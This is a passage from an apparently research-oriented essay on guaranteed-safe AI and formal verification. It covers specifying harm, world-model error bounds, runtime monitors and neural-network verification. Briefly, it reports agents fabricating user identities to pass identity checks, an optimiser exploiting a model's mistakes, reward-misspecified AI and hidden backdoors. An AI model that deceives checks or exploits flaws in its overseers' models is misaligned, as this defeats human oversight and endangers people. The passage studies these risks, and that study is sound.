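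In his main answer, on 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, but said the question was which of them it would *classify* as good. Suppose its training data has three smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". It later sees new human smiles and some tiny smiley faces. One rule that fits the training data counts only the human smiles as good, and another counts the smiley faces too. The new pictures don't show which rule the programmers meant, and more computing power doesn't supply that information.

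Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". He replied that people constantly rely on agreeing about categories, and that nobody thinks a tiny smiley face is a human. Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they do.

Hibbard looks right about recognition, since ordinary image software can now tell a drawing of a smile from a smiling person. But his last reply leaves the same difficulty in defining "agreeing". Yudkowsky had already imagined tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!", and an AI might know that they aren't people and still get its reward from them. In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, he added that even a perfectly defined human smile would be the wrong target, because the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

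A proof about Hibbard's 2001 machine would not have settled the argument. Let h(x) be the recogniser's score for a scene x, and suppose the AI always chooses the plan with the highest expected total of h. Someone might prove that it does this correctly and that its rewrites never alter h. Both statements could be true of an AI that fills the galaxy with smiley faces. To rule that out, the proof would also need

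> if h(x) is high, then the people in x are happy

and nobody can prove this without a formal definition of "happy", which the recogniser was meant to make unnecessary. Hibbard didn't expect a proof anyway. He thought a proof of "perpetual friendliness" was impossible, so that "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

### A delivery robot that must not injure anyone

The same difficulty arises with much simpler aims. Suppose a company wants to prove that its delivery robot will not injure a person. A first attempt might be:

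> For every person p, time t and action a: if the robot does a at time t, then a does not cause an injury to p.

The logic is simple, but a verifier also needs definitions of the ordinary words. Each definition below seems reasonable at first, but the robot could satisfy it in a way nobody wants.

| Term | Possible definition | What the robot could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Anything the camera software labels a person with at least 50% confidence | Hit someone under a blanket, or hit anyone while its camera points at the sky |
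| Injury | Contact with a force above 100 newtons | Spill hot soup on someone, or nudge them gently into traffic |
| Cause | The injury would not have happened without the action | Topple a shelf onto someone together with a second robot, if either push alone would have been enough |
| Action | Any movement during a delivery | Park across a fire exit |

Broader definitions of harm can be too strict for a robot to do its job. If failing to help counts as harm, a delivery robot may have to abandon its parcels to look for people in danger. If the rule requires zero chance of injury, the robot can never leave the depot. Its operator could instead allow a one-in-a-million chance of injury per delivery, but with 100 million deliveries a year, that permits an average of 100 injuries. Someone has to judge whether that is acceptable, since a proof can't settle it.

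### Three ways to avoid a full definition

One answer is to prove only narrow prohibitions. The company could require the robot to be able to stop before it reaches any object. If it travels at v metres a second, reacts in τ seconds and brakes at b metres per second squared, it needs this much room to stop:

> vτ + v²/(2b)

A robot moving at 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, travels 2 metres before it stops. This takes 1.5 seconds, in which someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers another 2.25 metres. The rule therefore requires 4.25 metres of clear space. If the robot moves at half a metre a second, the rule still requires about 1.4 metres, so the robot would have to move very slowly along a busy pavement.

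This rule treats a child and a bollard alike, so nobody has to define "person". It rules out hitting people at speed, provided they walk no faster than assumed, but it doesn't cover the soup or the fire exit.

A second answer is to limit all side effects. The rule might require that, after the robot leaves, everything except the parcel is as it would have been if the robot had never come. This covers spilled soup, blocked fire exits and many harms that nobody thought to list. But if the parcel contains medicine, the rule also forbids the patient's recovery, so the company has to list the effects it wants. It also needs a world model that can predict what would have happened without the robot.

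It is easier to compare the street with how it looked before the robot arrived, but then the robot has a reason to stop a resident from opening a window, because that also changes the street. If the rule allows small effects, someone must also decide how many scratched doors are as bad as a broken wrist, which again requires a judgement about harm.

The third answer is to learn the specification from people and track what remains uncertain. An AI that considered both of Yudkowsky's rules would notice that they give different results for smiley faces, and could ask before making any. With several candidate definitions of injury, the guarantee works as it does with several world models. No proof can reduce the chance that none of the definitions is right.

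An AI that considered every possible definition of harm could not leave out the right one, but it would learn nothing about new cases from labelled examples. For example, there are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After people have labelled ten pictures, 64 ways still fit the labels. Each of the other six pictures is a smile in exactly half of them, so an AI that gave all 64 equal weight would have to ask about every new picture. To avoid this, the AI has to favour some definitions from the start, and the guarantee depends on how good that choice is.

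The answers to some questions can't be learned from old examples. *Magical Categories* points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't show whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody then was on life support. An AI that invents new technology will create more cases like this.

### Translating requirements into formal language

Even when people know what they want, they have to express it in formal language, and AI now does much of this translation. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Leading language models wrote formulas with valid syntax more than 90 percent of the time, but the formulas often had the wrong meaning. A verifier could then approve an unsafe plan because it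 had checked the wrong property.

Their main figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. The tasks were simple, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms. A program compared each answer with the correct one, allowing for different ways to write the same problem. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and 94.4 percent described a problem that could be solved, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The best model with extra training described the right problem 34.2 percent of the time. Many of the errors came from declaring types of object that the given version of PDDL didn't use, so the models hadn't always misunderstood the request.

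Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on samples of up to 60 problems from the same benchmark in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, letting each model revise its answers twice. GPT-4.1-mini got the meaning right 27 to 42 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 93 to 98 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 every time. The sampled problems were probably easier than most of the benchmark, but all three models faced the same kind, so the improvement seems real.

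Results are less clear for harder problems, which involve durations and quantities. At least 93 percent of the two stronger models' answers passed automatic checks, but only 7 to 25 percent matched the reference answer exactly. An answer can differ from the reference and still be right, so the true success rate is somewhere in between.

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested language models on 90 goals that employees of a software company had written in ordinary language. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly. Half the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, and the correct response was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of these 45 goals. This error is especially relevant to harm. If a robot's formal vocabulary covers only positions and speeds,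 no formula in it means "don't frighten people", but a translator may produce one anyway.

Results are much worse in some other formal languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) mostly tested models that anyone can download, and found that at most 8.6 percent of specifications for systems with many interacting parts were correct. By contrast, *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports good results in three scenarios from a method that removes unverifiable requirements before translating the rest.

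So the survey's best-known figures are out of date for simple planning tasks. Dantas and colleagues were also cautious about them, giving seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. But all these tests rely on having a correct answer for comparison, and nobody has one for "harm".

### Checking that a specification says what people meant

Deriving a specification from the program it is supposed to check is also risky. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but a bug makes it return the first. The faulty program satisfies both "the result is in the list", which is too weak, and "the result is the first number", which copies the bug. Only a specification requiring that no number in the list is larger than the result will expose the error.

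Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found both kinds of mistake. They gave three language models 1,403 small programs with their requirements, without revealing that 903 were wrong. Some wrong programs passed verification because the models' specifications were too weak or followed the faulty code. More elaborate instructions didn't fully solve the problem. The specifications were worse at identifying wrong programs than a method that reasons about the code in ordinary language.

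Wang and colleagues looked for such mistakes by checking each specification against up to 40 test cases. A good specification should accept correct results and reject incorrect ones, so the tests need to include both. For the delivery robot, engineers could write down scenes such as "waits for a child to cross" and "pushes a man slowly into the road", then check which the specification allows.

Someone other than the author can also review the specification and explain in plain words what it permits. AI can help, but some models are unreliable reviewers. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. In the other 11, the model had rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three unfaithful ones.

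Engineers can also try to prove consequences they expect to follow from the specification. If it requires only that the result be in the list, they cannot prove that the result is at least as large as every other number, and the failed attempt reveals the gap. For the robot, they might try to prove that it never leaves anyone in the path of a car. They should also prove that the specification lets it deliver a parcel, since a robot that never moves would satisfy many safety rules. The seL4 team used this method when it proved security properties of its kernel's specification.

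All three methods depend on someone thinking of the right case, reading or consequence. They work best when the system does a familiar job, because people already know many of the ways it can go wrong.

### When a partial specification is enough

Goertzel and Pitt argued that a proof of friendliness would need a formal definition of friendliness. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a partial specification can still exclude the worst outcomes. For example, a specification can forbid a laboratory machine from making the DNA of a known virus without defining human welfare.

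The reply is convincing when the outcome depends on something that can be named in the specification and the system has no other way to cause that outcome. The water tank meets both conditions, because water can enter only through the valve. An AI agent with many tools may not meet them. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled customers' requests under a company's rules. Even when monitors blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some made up user identities to get past the identity checks. The remaining tasks include some that the agents never finished, so the figure doesn't mean that 95 percent ended in harm.

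Rules about whole sequences of actions can do better. Agent-C, another system in the survey, enforces rules such as "check the customer's identity before opening the account". When the model is about to break a rule, Agent-C steers it to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. These results came from a closed setting, where people could list the available actions in advance.

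As with testing, people can correct a partial specification only if they can recover from the first harm it left out. The company can add a rule about hot liquids after its robot spills soup on someone, but some harms are harder to recover from.

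## Whether a model of the world can be accurate enough

Even with a perfect definition of harm, a verifier needs a world model to work out which actions would cause harm. The water tank's model has one valve and a few numbers, but a model for an AI that designs medicines or advises voters would have to include human bodies and minds. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build such a model.

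### Dickson's objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the computer system that helped it land, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or whether a transistor might fail on the way down. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40.

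He thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing, because they involve living things. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which had 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

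A simulation also needs data on the state of the body at the start. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Misinformation may be harder still. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will put an answer in a political speech or email it to a friend, and so can't know whose minds to model. What counts as misinformation is also unclear, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

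Dickson doesn't expect AI to solve these problems in time. He accepts that it will help with proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon produce the models or the data. He also asks how anyone would know that the DNA synthesiser in front of them matches the one described in a proof, with the same wiring and no hidden backdoor. That would take continual physical inspection, rather than just a certificate that anyone can check. He still expects formal methods to help find bugs and make cars and drones safer.

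Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers on the subject claim far too much.

### Jilk on actions and consequences

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had already made a more abstract version of the argument. He distinguishes an AI's intentions, its actions and their consequences. Rules about actions are relatively easy to enforce, because a separate program can check each output against the rules and block any that break them. Once verified, this program needn't change every time the AI learns something.

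People mostly care about the consequences of an AI's outputs, so whoever writes the rules it must follow has to work backwards from good outcomes to the outputs that produce them. This requires a world model. Jilk points out that even physics and chemistry are incomplete, and that in chaotic systems small differences at the start soon become large. An AI that deals with people also needs models of psychology and society, which are far less successful than models of physics.

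Some designers avoid the difficulty by verifying only the part of an AI that makes high-level decisions. Jilk thinks such proofs establish that an AI has good intentions but don't cover how it interprets its surroundings or carries out its decisions. He compares them to a proof that a component always outputs "good action", which is easy to produce even though the rest of the system determines what the AI actually does.

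Jilk concludes that nobody can guarantee good outcomes from a general AI, and that people should stop using "language of certainty" about it. This seems right if the guarantee is that *every* outcome will be good. His objection is weaker against a guarantee that only limits one particular bad outcome, because a model can leave out most of the world and still be accurate enough to support it. Jilk allows that these methods may be useful in narrow areas.

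### Replies from Omohundro and Ammann

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson, made in a long series of comments, is that people should design systems they can model instead of trying to model whatever already exists. A DNA synthesiser, for example, could be built to make only sequences with a digital signature from an authority that had judged them safe, and to erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then be about electronics and cryptography. The machine wouldn't have to predict disease, because experts would still judge the biology.

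This makes the world model much smaller but weakens the guarantee. If the experts approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it without violating its specification. A commenter on Dickson's essay thought he had attacked a harder proposal than his opponents were making. That seems right about Omohundro's version. However, one example from Dalrymple and colleagues aims to limit the risk of harmful uses of DNA, and a signature alone can't establish how large that risk is.

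Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in daily life, so the models have a firm foundation. Others replied that knowing the laws is different from being able to calculate with them, and that engineers often rely on measurements instead. He answered that people can sometimes prove a useful limit without simulating anything. One of his examples is a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, its energy E stays constant:

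> E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The first term is never negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point. Another commenter doubted that minds follow any law this simple. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within limits.

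He was right that AI would soon be much better at proofs. In 2024 he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026, and AI has since done at least that well. This doesn't settle his argument with Dickson, because Dickson's doubts were about the models of the world.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions, which answers part of Dickson's objection. The tank's model is an example, since it gives only the *most* water that can enter in a second.

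### A car that doesn't cause crashes

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (Manheim, 2024) tries to show how this could work on real roads. The proposed car would have a verified operating-system kernel and sensors with measured failure rates. A neural network could do the driving, but simpler, verified code would stop it from breaking formal rules. The rules come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

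One of these rules sets the gap between a car and the one in front. In a simplified form, the gap must be at least

> vτ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, τ its reaction time and b the weakest braking it can rely on. The car in front has speed u and brakes at B or less. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres a second, the reaction time is one second, b is 6 metres per second squared and B is 8. The gap must then be about 49 metres. If worn tyres reduce b to 4, the car needs about 86 metres, so at 49 it could hit the car in front while obeying a rule that someone had correctly proved safe.

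Manheim claims only that such a car wouldn't *cause* accidents if its sensors work and other people follow the rules. A reckless driver could still hit it. One critic objected that real pedestrians don't follow the rules, and that the car might misjudge a slippery road.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the car's uncertainty about things it had never encountered would have to be exactly right. He suggested describing safety as "modulo assumptions", meaning safety if the assumptions hold, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed his title, but maintained that his narrower claim was still correct.

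### How model error enters the guarantee

The earlier bound of ε + δ allowed for a chance δ that none of the models was right. A similar formula applies when a model is slightly wrong at every step.

Call everything that happens during the guaranteed period a *history*. The model gives a probability to every possible set of histories, such as "all those in which the tank overflows", and so does the world, if its behaviour is treated as random. The *total variation distance* between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any such set. If this distance is at most δ, and someone has proved that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, then

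> P_world(harm) ≤ P_M(harm) + δ ≤ ε + δ

Suppose an AI takes 10,000 steps. At each step, whatever has happened so far, the model's prediction is within a distance of one in 100,000 of the truth. Now imagine running the model and the world side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible. They will come apart at any given step with a probability of at most one in 100,000. The chance that they come apart at some point is therefore at most

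> 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1

So δ may be as high as 0.1. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is only that the chance of harm is at most 0.100001, or about 10 percent. Reducing δ to one in a million would require an error of at most one in 10 billion at each step.

This is the worst case, in which every error makes harm more likely. If the model is wrong only about the colour of passing cars, the real risk may be very close to ε. Total variation can also be much too strict. If a model always predicts 20.1 degrees when the temperature is 20.2, its distance from the truth is 1, the maximum, although the error may not matter. Engineers can avoid this by comparing only the events that affect safety, or by predicting a range.

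Nobody can prove what δ is for the real world, so engineers have to estimate it from data. Suppose the model predicts a range at each step, and they watch 300,000 steps without seeing anything outside it. By the 3/N rule, the chance of leaving the range is probably below one in 100,000 per step. Showing that it is below one in 10 billion would take about 30 billion such steps, under the same conditions as in actual use.

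The proof therefore still depends on testing, but people test the model of the world instead of the AI. This is often an advantage, because measurements of a valve can support proofs about many controllers, including ones that nobody has ever run.

### What the remedies cost

Ammann's main remedy is to use a set of models wide enough to include whatever the real system does, which she calls a *sound overapproximation*. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the set, so a larger set rules out more plans, including good ones.

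Uncertainty is a particular problem in chaotic systems, where it can grow quickly. If uncertainty about an object's position starts at a millimetre and doubles every second, it is about a metre after 10 seconds and a kilometre after 20. The model is still correct after 20 seconds, but it can't be used to rule out a collision with anything within a kilometre. One critic of Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that people could build models that are both sound and informative enough to be useful. Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology.

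A simpler remedy is to assume pessimistic values for the few quantities that matter most. Lowering the tank's threshold from 92 to 88 litres leaves the household with 4 litres less hot water. For DNA orders, Manheim would allow only those that people are reasonably sure are safe, and would accept many more false alarms than missed dangers. A company that receives 10,000 harmless orders a day and wrongly refuses 5 percent of them turns away 500 orders a day. It can also be unclear which assumption is pessimistic, because a high inflow makes the tank more likely to overflow but less likely to run dry.

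People can also monitor the system and switch it to a safe mode if observations no longer fit the model. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers found the soft rubber of the bat hard to model, so they approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this approximation is, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted and switch control to a backup.

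In a related design called *black-box simplex*, the verifier only has to prove, over the next few steps, that a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that an advanced controller will be safe forever. Model errors then have less time to build up between checks.

The same critic of Ammann's post thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". It would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional, but this guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring is a way to find out whether the model still fits the world.

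Monitoring works only if there is some warning and a safe mode to switch to. A car can often pull over, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. Even for cars, *Certified Control* (2020) argued that the usual kind of monitor lacks at least one of three essential properties, and tested a different design in simulation and on a physical racecar. Dietterich added that companies cut budgets and lose the staff who do the monitoring.

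The last remedy is to keep the AI to tasks where people have tested the physics thoroughly, such as controlling pumps in a closed plant. This probably gives the most reliable guarantees, but it excludes most of what people want from a general AI. Jilk thinks even some confidence in good outcomes requires strong restrictions on what an AI can do and where it operates.

### When the AI searches for the model's mistakes

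The arithmetic so far assumes that model errors are accidental. But a capable AI may compare millions of plans and choose the one that looks best in the model, and a plan can look best because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in a million, and the wrongly approved plans look unusually good because they seem to avoid some real difficulty. Someone who tries a few ordinary plans will almost certainly never encounter one. An AI that compares 10 million plans will find about ten and will probably choose one of them, even if it isn't hostile.

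The bound therefore requires a δ that holds for the plan the AI chooses. A model might be accurate to one in a million for the plans people usually make but completely wrong about the AI's plan.

Omohundro gives Rowhammer as a real example of an attack on a model. Computer memory normally behaves as its digital model predicts. But if a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly, electrical effects can change bits in neighbouring cells, which is impossible in the model. Ordinary programs rarely do this, but attackers do it deliberately to steal secret keys. Omohundro wants to include the electrical effects in the model and rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous patterns.

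Omohundro defended approximate models by pointing out that the world's 5 million bridges rarely fall down. A commenter replied that the design rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that followed every rule and still had a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He proposed proving safety against every action available to a specified class of adversaries, but the list of available actions is then another part of the model that could be wrong.

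Another option is to limit the search. If a trusted program picks at random from the best 1 percent of ordinary plans, the chance of picking a wrongly approved one is at most 100 times the original rate. In the example above, that is one in 10,000 instead of near certainty. The drawback is that the AI can't use its best plan, or any plan unlike the ones people already make.

### From circuits to persuasion

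How serious these problems are depends on the area. The table goes roughly from the best-modelled to the worst.

| Area | What people can model well | What a model may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital hardware | The logic of a circuit | Electrical effects, timing, faulty parts |
| Aircraft | Motion over the next minute or so | Mechanical faults, pilots who don't follow instructions |
| Power grids | The flow of current through known equipment | Weather, and equipment or companies that don't do as expected |
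| Drug effects | Some of the chemistry, and average effects in past trials | Rare side effects, unusual patients |
| Persuasion | Average effects in past experiments | What one person will believe and do next |

Models of digital hardware are the most accurate, partly because manufacturers design chips to match them. Claude's 2026 proofs about 123 software libraries benefit from this, although timing attacks and Rowhammer show that the match isn't perfect.

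Aircraft are also fairly predictable. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified part of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. They assumed that the aircraft would respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical problems. They used simulations to examine cases where the proof had revealed possible trouble.

The physics of power grids is well understood too, but a grid also depends on many companies doing their jobs. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages rose out of control. The Spanish government's inquiry found that some power stations had done less to hold the voltage down than they were supposed to. A safety proof that assumed they would do what was required could have been mathematically valid, but it would not have ruled out the blackout, because that assumption was false.

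Models of how drugs affect people are much weaker. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work or turn out to be harmful. A verifier could still prove that a pump never exceeds the dose a doctor has set, but the proof would not show that the dose is safe for a particular patient.

Persuasion is probably the hardest case. If a model allows for people reacting to a message in any way, a verifier would have to reject almost everything an AI might write. A narrower model needs evidence about how people react. Experiments can measure average reactions, but an AI could write a message that nobody has tested, for a person unlike anyone in the experiments.

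## Whether proofs can be found for systems as large as today's AI

Even with a good specification and an accurate world model, someone still has to find the proof. Researchers can try to prove something about the behaviour of a trained neural network, or they can have an AI write ordinary software together with a proof that the software meets a specification. AI has become very good at writing verified software, but proofs about trained networks still work only for networks much smaller than a large language model.

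### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A neural network is a very long formula made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *parameters*, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, it passes on 0 instead if the total is negative. Training determines the values of the parameters.

A neural network verifier usually tries to show that the output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. Trying the inputs one at a time would take far too long, so the verifier calculates with ranges of numbers instead. The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*.

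Suppose a network with two neurons controls a tap. Its input x is the flow someone asks for, from 0 to 2 litres a minute, and its output y is the flow the tap delivers. The neurons compute a and b:

> a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − b

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Since x is between 0 and 2, a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1. So y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. The specification does hold, but this calculation is too crude to prove it because it combines the largest a with the smallest b. These two values can't occur together, since a is 2 only when x is 2, and b is then 1.

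The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the region:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then b = 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y never exceeds 1. Splitting helps because each neuron is either always on or always off within a part, which makes the network a much simpler formula there. But a network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, far too many to check one by one even for n = 300. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by recording roughly how each neuron depends on the input and splitting only where the bounds are still too loose.

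### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

In the best-known early example, from 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 neural networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Some proofs took days, and some calculations never finished.

These networks are now a routine test for verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which the networks were one of 24 benchmarks in the main track, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the track's 3,373 problems (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. The second-place program solved 3,108, and its developers built it in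 two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The networks in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but most of the properties were narrow. A typical one is that an image classifier gives the same answer for a particular photograph when each pixel gets brighter or darker by at most 1/255 of the full range. For the largest network, some problems allowed only a single pixel to change. A proof like this covers only one photograph and its near-copies. The 94 percent is also not a success rate for networks in general, because the contestants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track.

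Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One of the contest's classifiers sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5 percent right, while ordinary networks get well over 90 percent. For 66 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could confirm that the classifier's answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 percent right and 35 percent confirmed.

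These proofs also have a larger trusted base than most proofs in Lean. The organisers describe proof certificates as a longer-term goal and don't require them, so people have to trust the verifier itself. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and the program in fourth place gave 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

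Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have a trillion or more. A trillion is about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the contest had. The gap is wider for *transformers*, the type of network behind language models. The contest included two small transformers for classifying images, but a trillion parameters is 13 million times the 76,000 that each had at most.

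One benchmark does involve language, but its networks have only about 4,000 parameters. They classify sentences, for instance to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network correctly classifies every input within a certain range of those numbers. The range covers a list of rephrasings that the benchmark's designers generated, but a new rephrasing might fall outside it. The language model is part of the trusted base, although it is the part that people would most like to verify.

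### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A verifier could do less work if people knew how a network reached its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a very simple task, outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers to do this, which were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

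A network that takes four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This soon becomes impossible with longer inputs, since ten numbers would give about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out what the networks had learned. A transformer gives each part of its input a certain amount of *attention*, meaning influence on the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network then copies whatever gets the most attention. A proof can check these two facts about the parameters directly and work out which inputs the network must get right. It needs far fewer calculations, but it guarantees less:

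| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks in all three rows are equally accurate, and only the proofs differ. A guarantee of 95.3 percent allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, which would be far too many if any could be catastrophic. Some other proofs of about two million operations guaranteed almost nothing.

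The guarantees shrink because no explanation of a network is complete. Besides the parts that find the largest number, the network has small irregularities with no apparent pattern. Suppose 100 of these can each shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total shift is typically about 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all of them pushing the same way has to allow for a shift of 1. Gross and colleagues found that such errors quickly build up from one part of a network to the next, and consider this a key obstacle.

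They also found that more accurate explanations allowed better guarantees for the same length of proof. Researchers can therefore use the method to measure how good an explanation is, even when the guarantee is weak, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this purpose. But the method needs an explanation to start from, and nobody has one for a whole large language model that is anywhere near as complete as the one for these tiny networks.

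### Heuristic arguments instead of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies *heuristic arguments*. These treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them, in order to avoid assuming the worst about everything unexplained.

For example, someone might want to know how many ways a million can be written as the sum of two primes. There are 500,000 ways to split it into two positive whole numbers, and about 7.85 percent of the numbers up to a million are prime. If the two numbers in each pair were unrelated, both would be prime in about 500,000 × 0.0785², or 3,100, of the pairs. But the two numbers are either both odd or both even, and nearly all primes are odd, which doubles the estimate to about 6,200. The true number is 5,402, and further corrections would bring the estimate closer.

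An argument like this gives us very strong reason to believe that every huge even number is the sum of two primes. But it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture, and another connection nobody has noticed could make the estimate wrong.

ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often an AI would do something disastrous. In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to make such estimates for events too rare to show up in random tests. On small language models, searching for inputs likely to cause the event worked best. Methods based on the network's internal activity did less well but still beat ordinary random testing.

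The reasoning approach did much better in a simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. The paper's method doesn't run the network. It starts with a description of how the inputs vary and calculates how the first layer of neurons must vary as a result, then the second layer, and so on.

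A single neuron shows why this can be faster. Suppose its total follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron outputs that total, or 0 if the total is negative. A short calculation shows that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

For a whole network, the calculation must include how the neurons' values vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of these details makes the estimate more accurate but slower. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the mean squared error. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is encouraging because the rarest failures are the hardest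 to find by testing.

However, these networks were untrained and had random parameters. The accuracy results are averages over many such networks, so they don't guarantee a good estimate for any particular one. Training creates connections between neurons, which this kind of estimate may miss. A hidden backdoor would be an extreme case, since someone has arranged for many parts of the network to act together on one unlikely input. Heuristic arguments may turn out to be a much better kind of test, but so far they can't replace a proof against an adversary.

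### When AI finds the proofs

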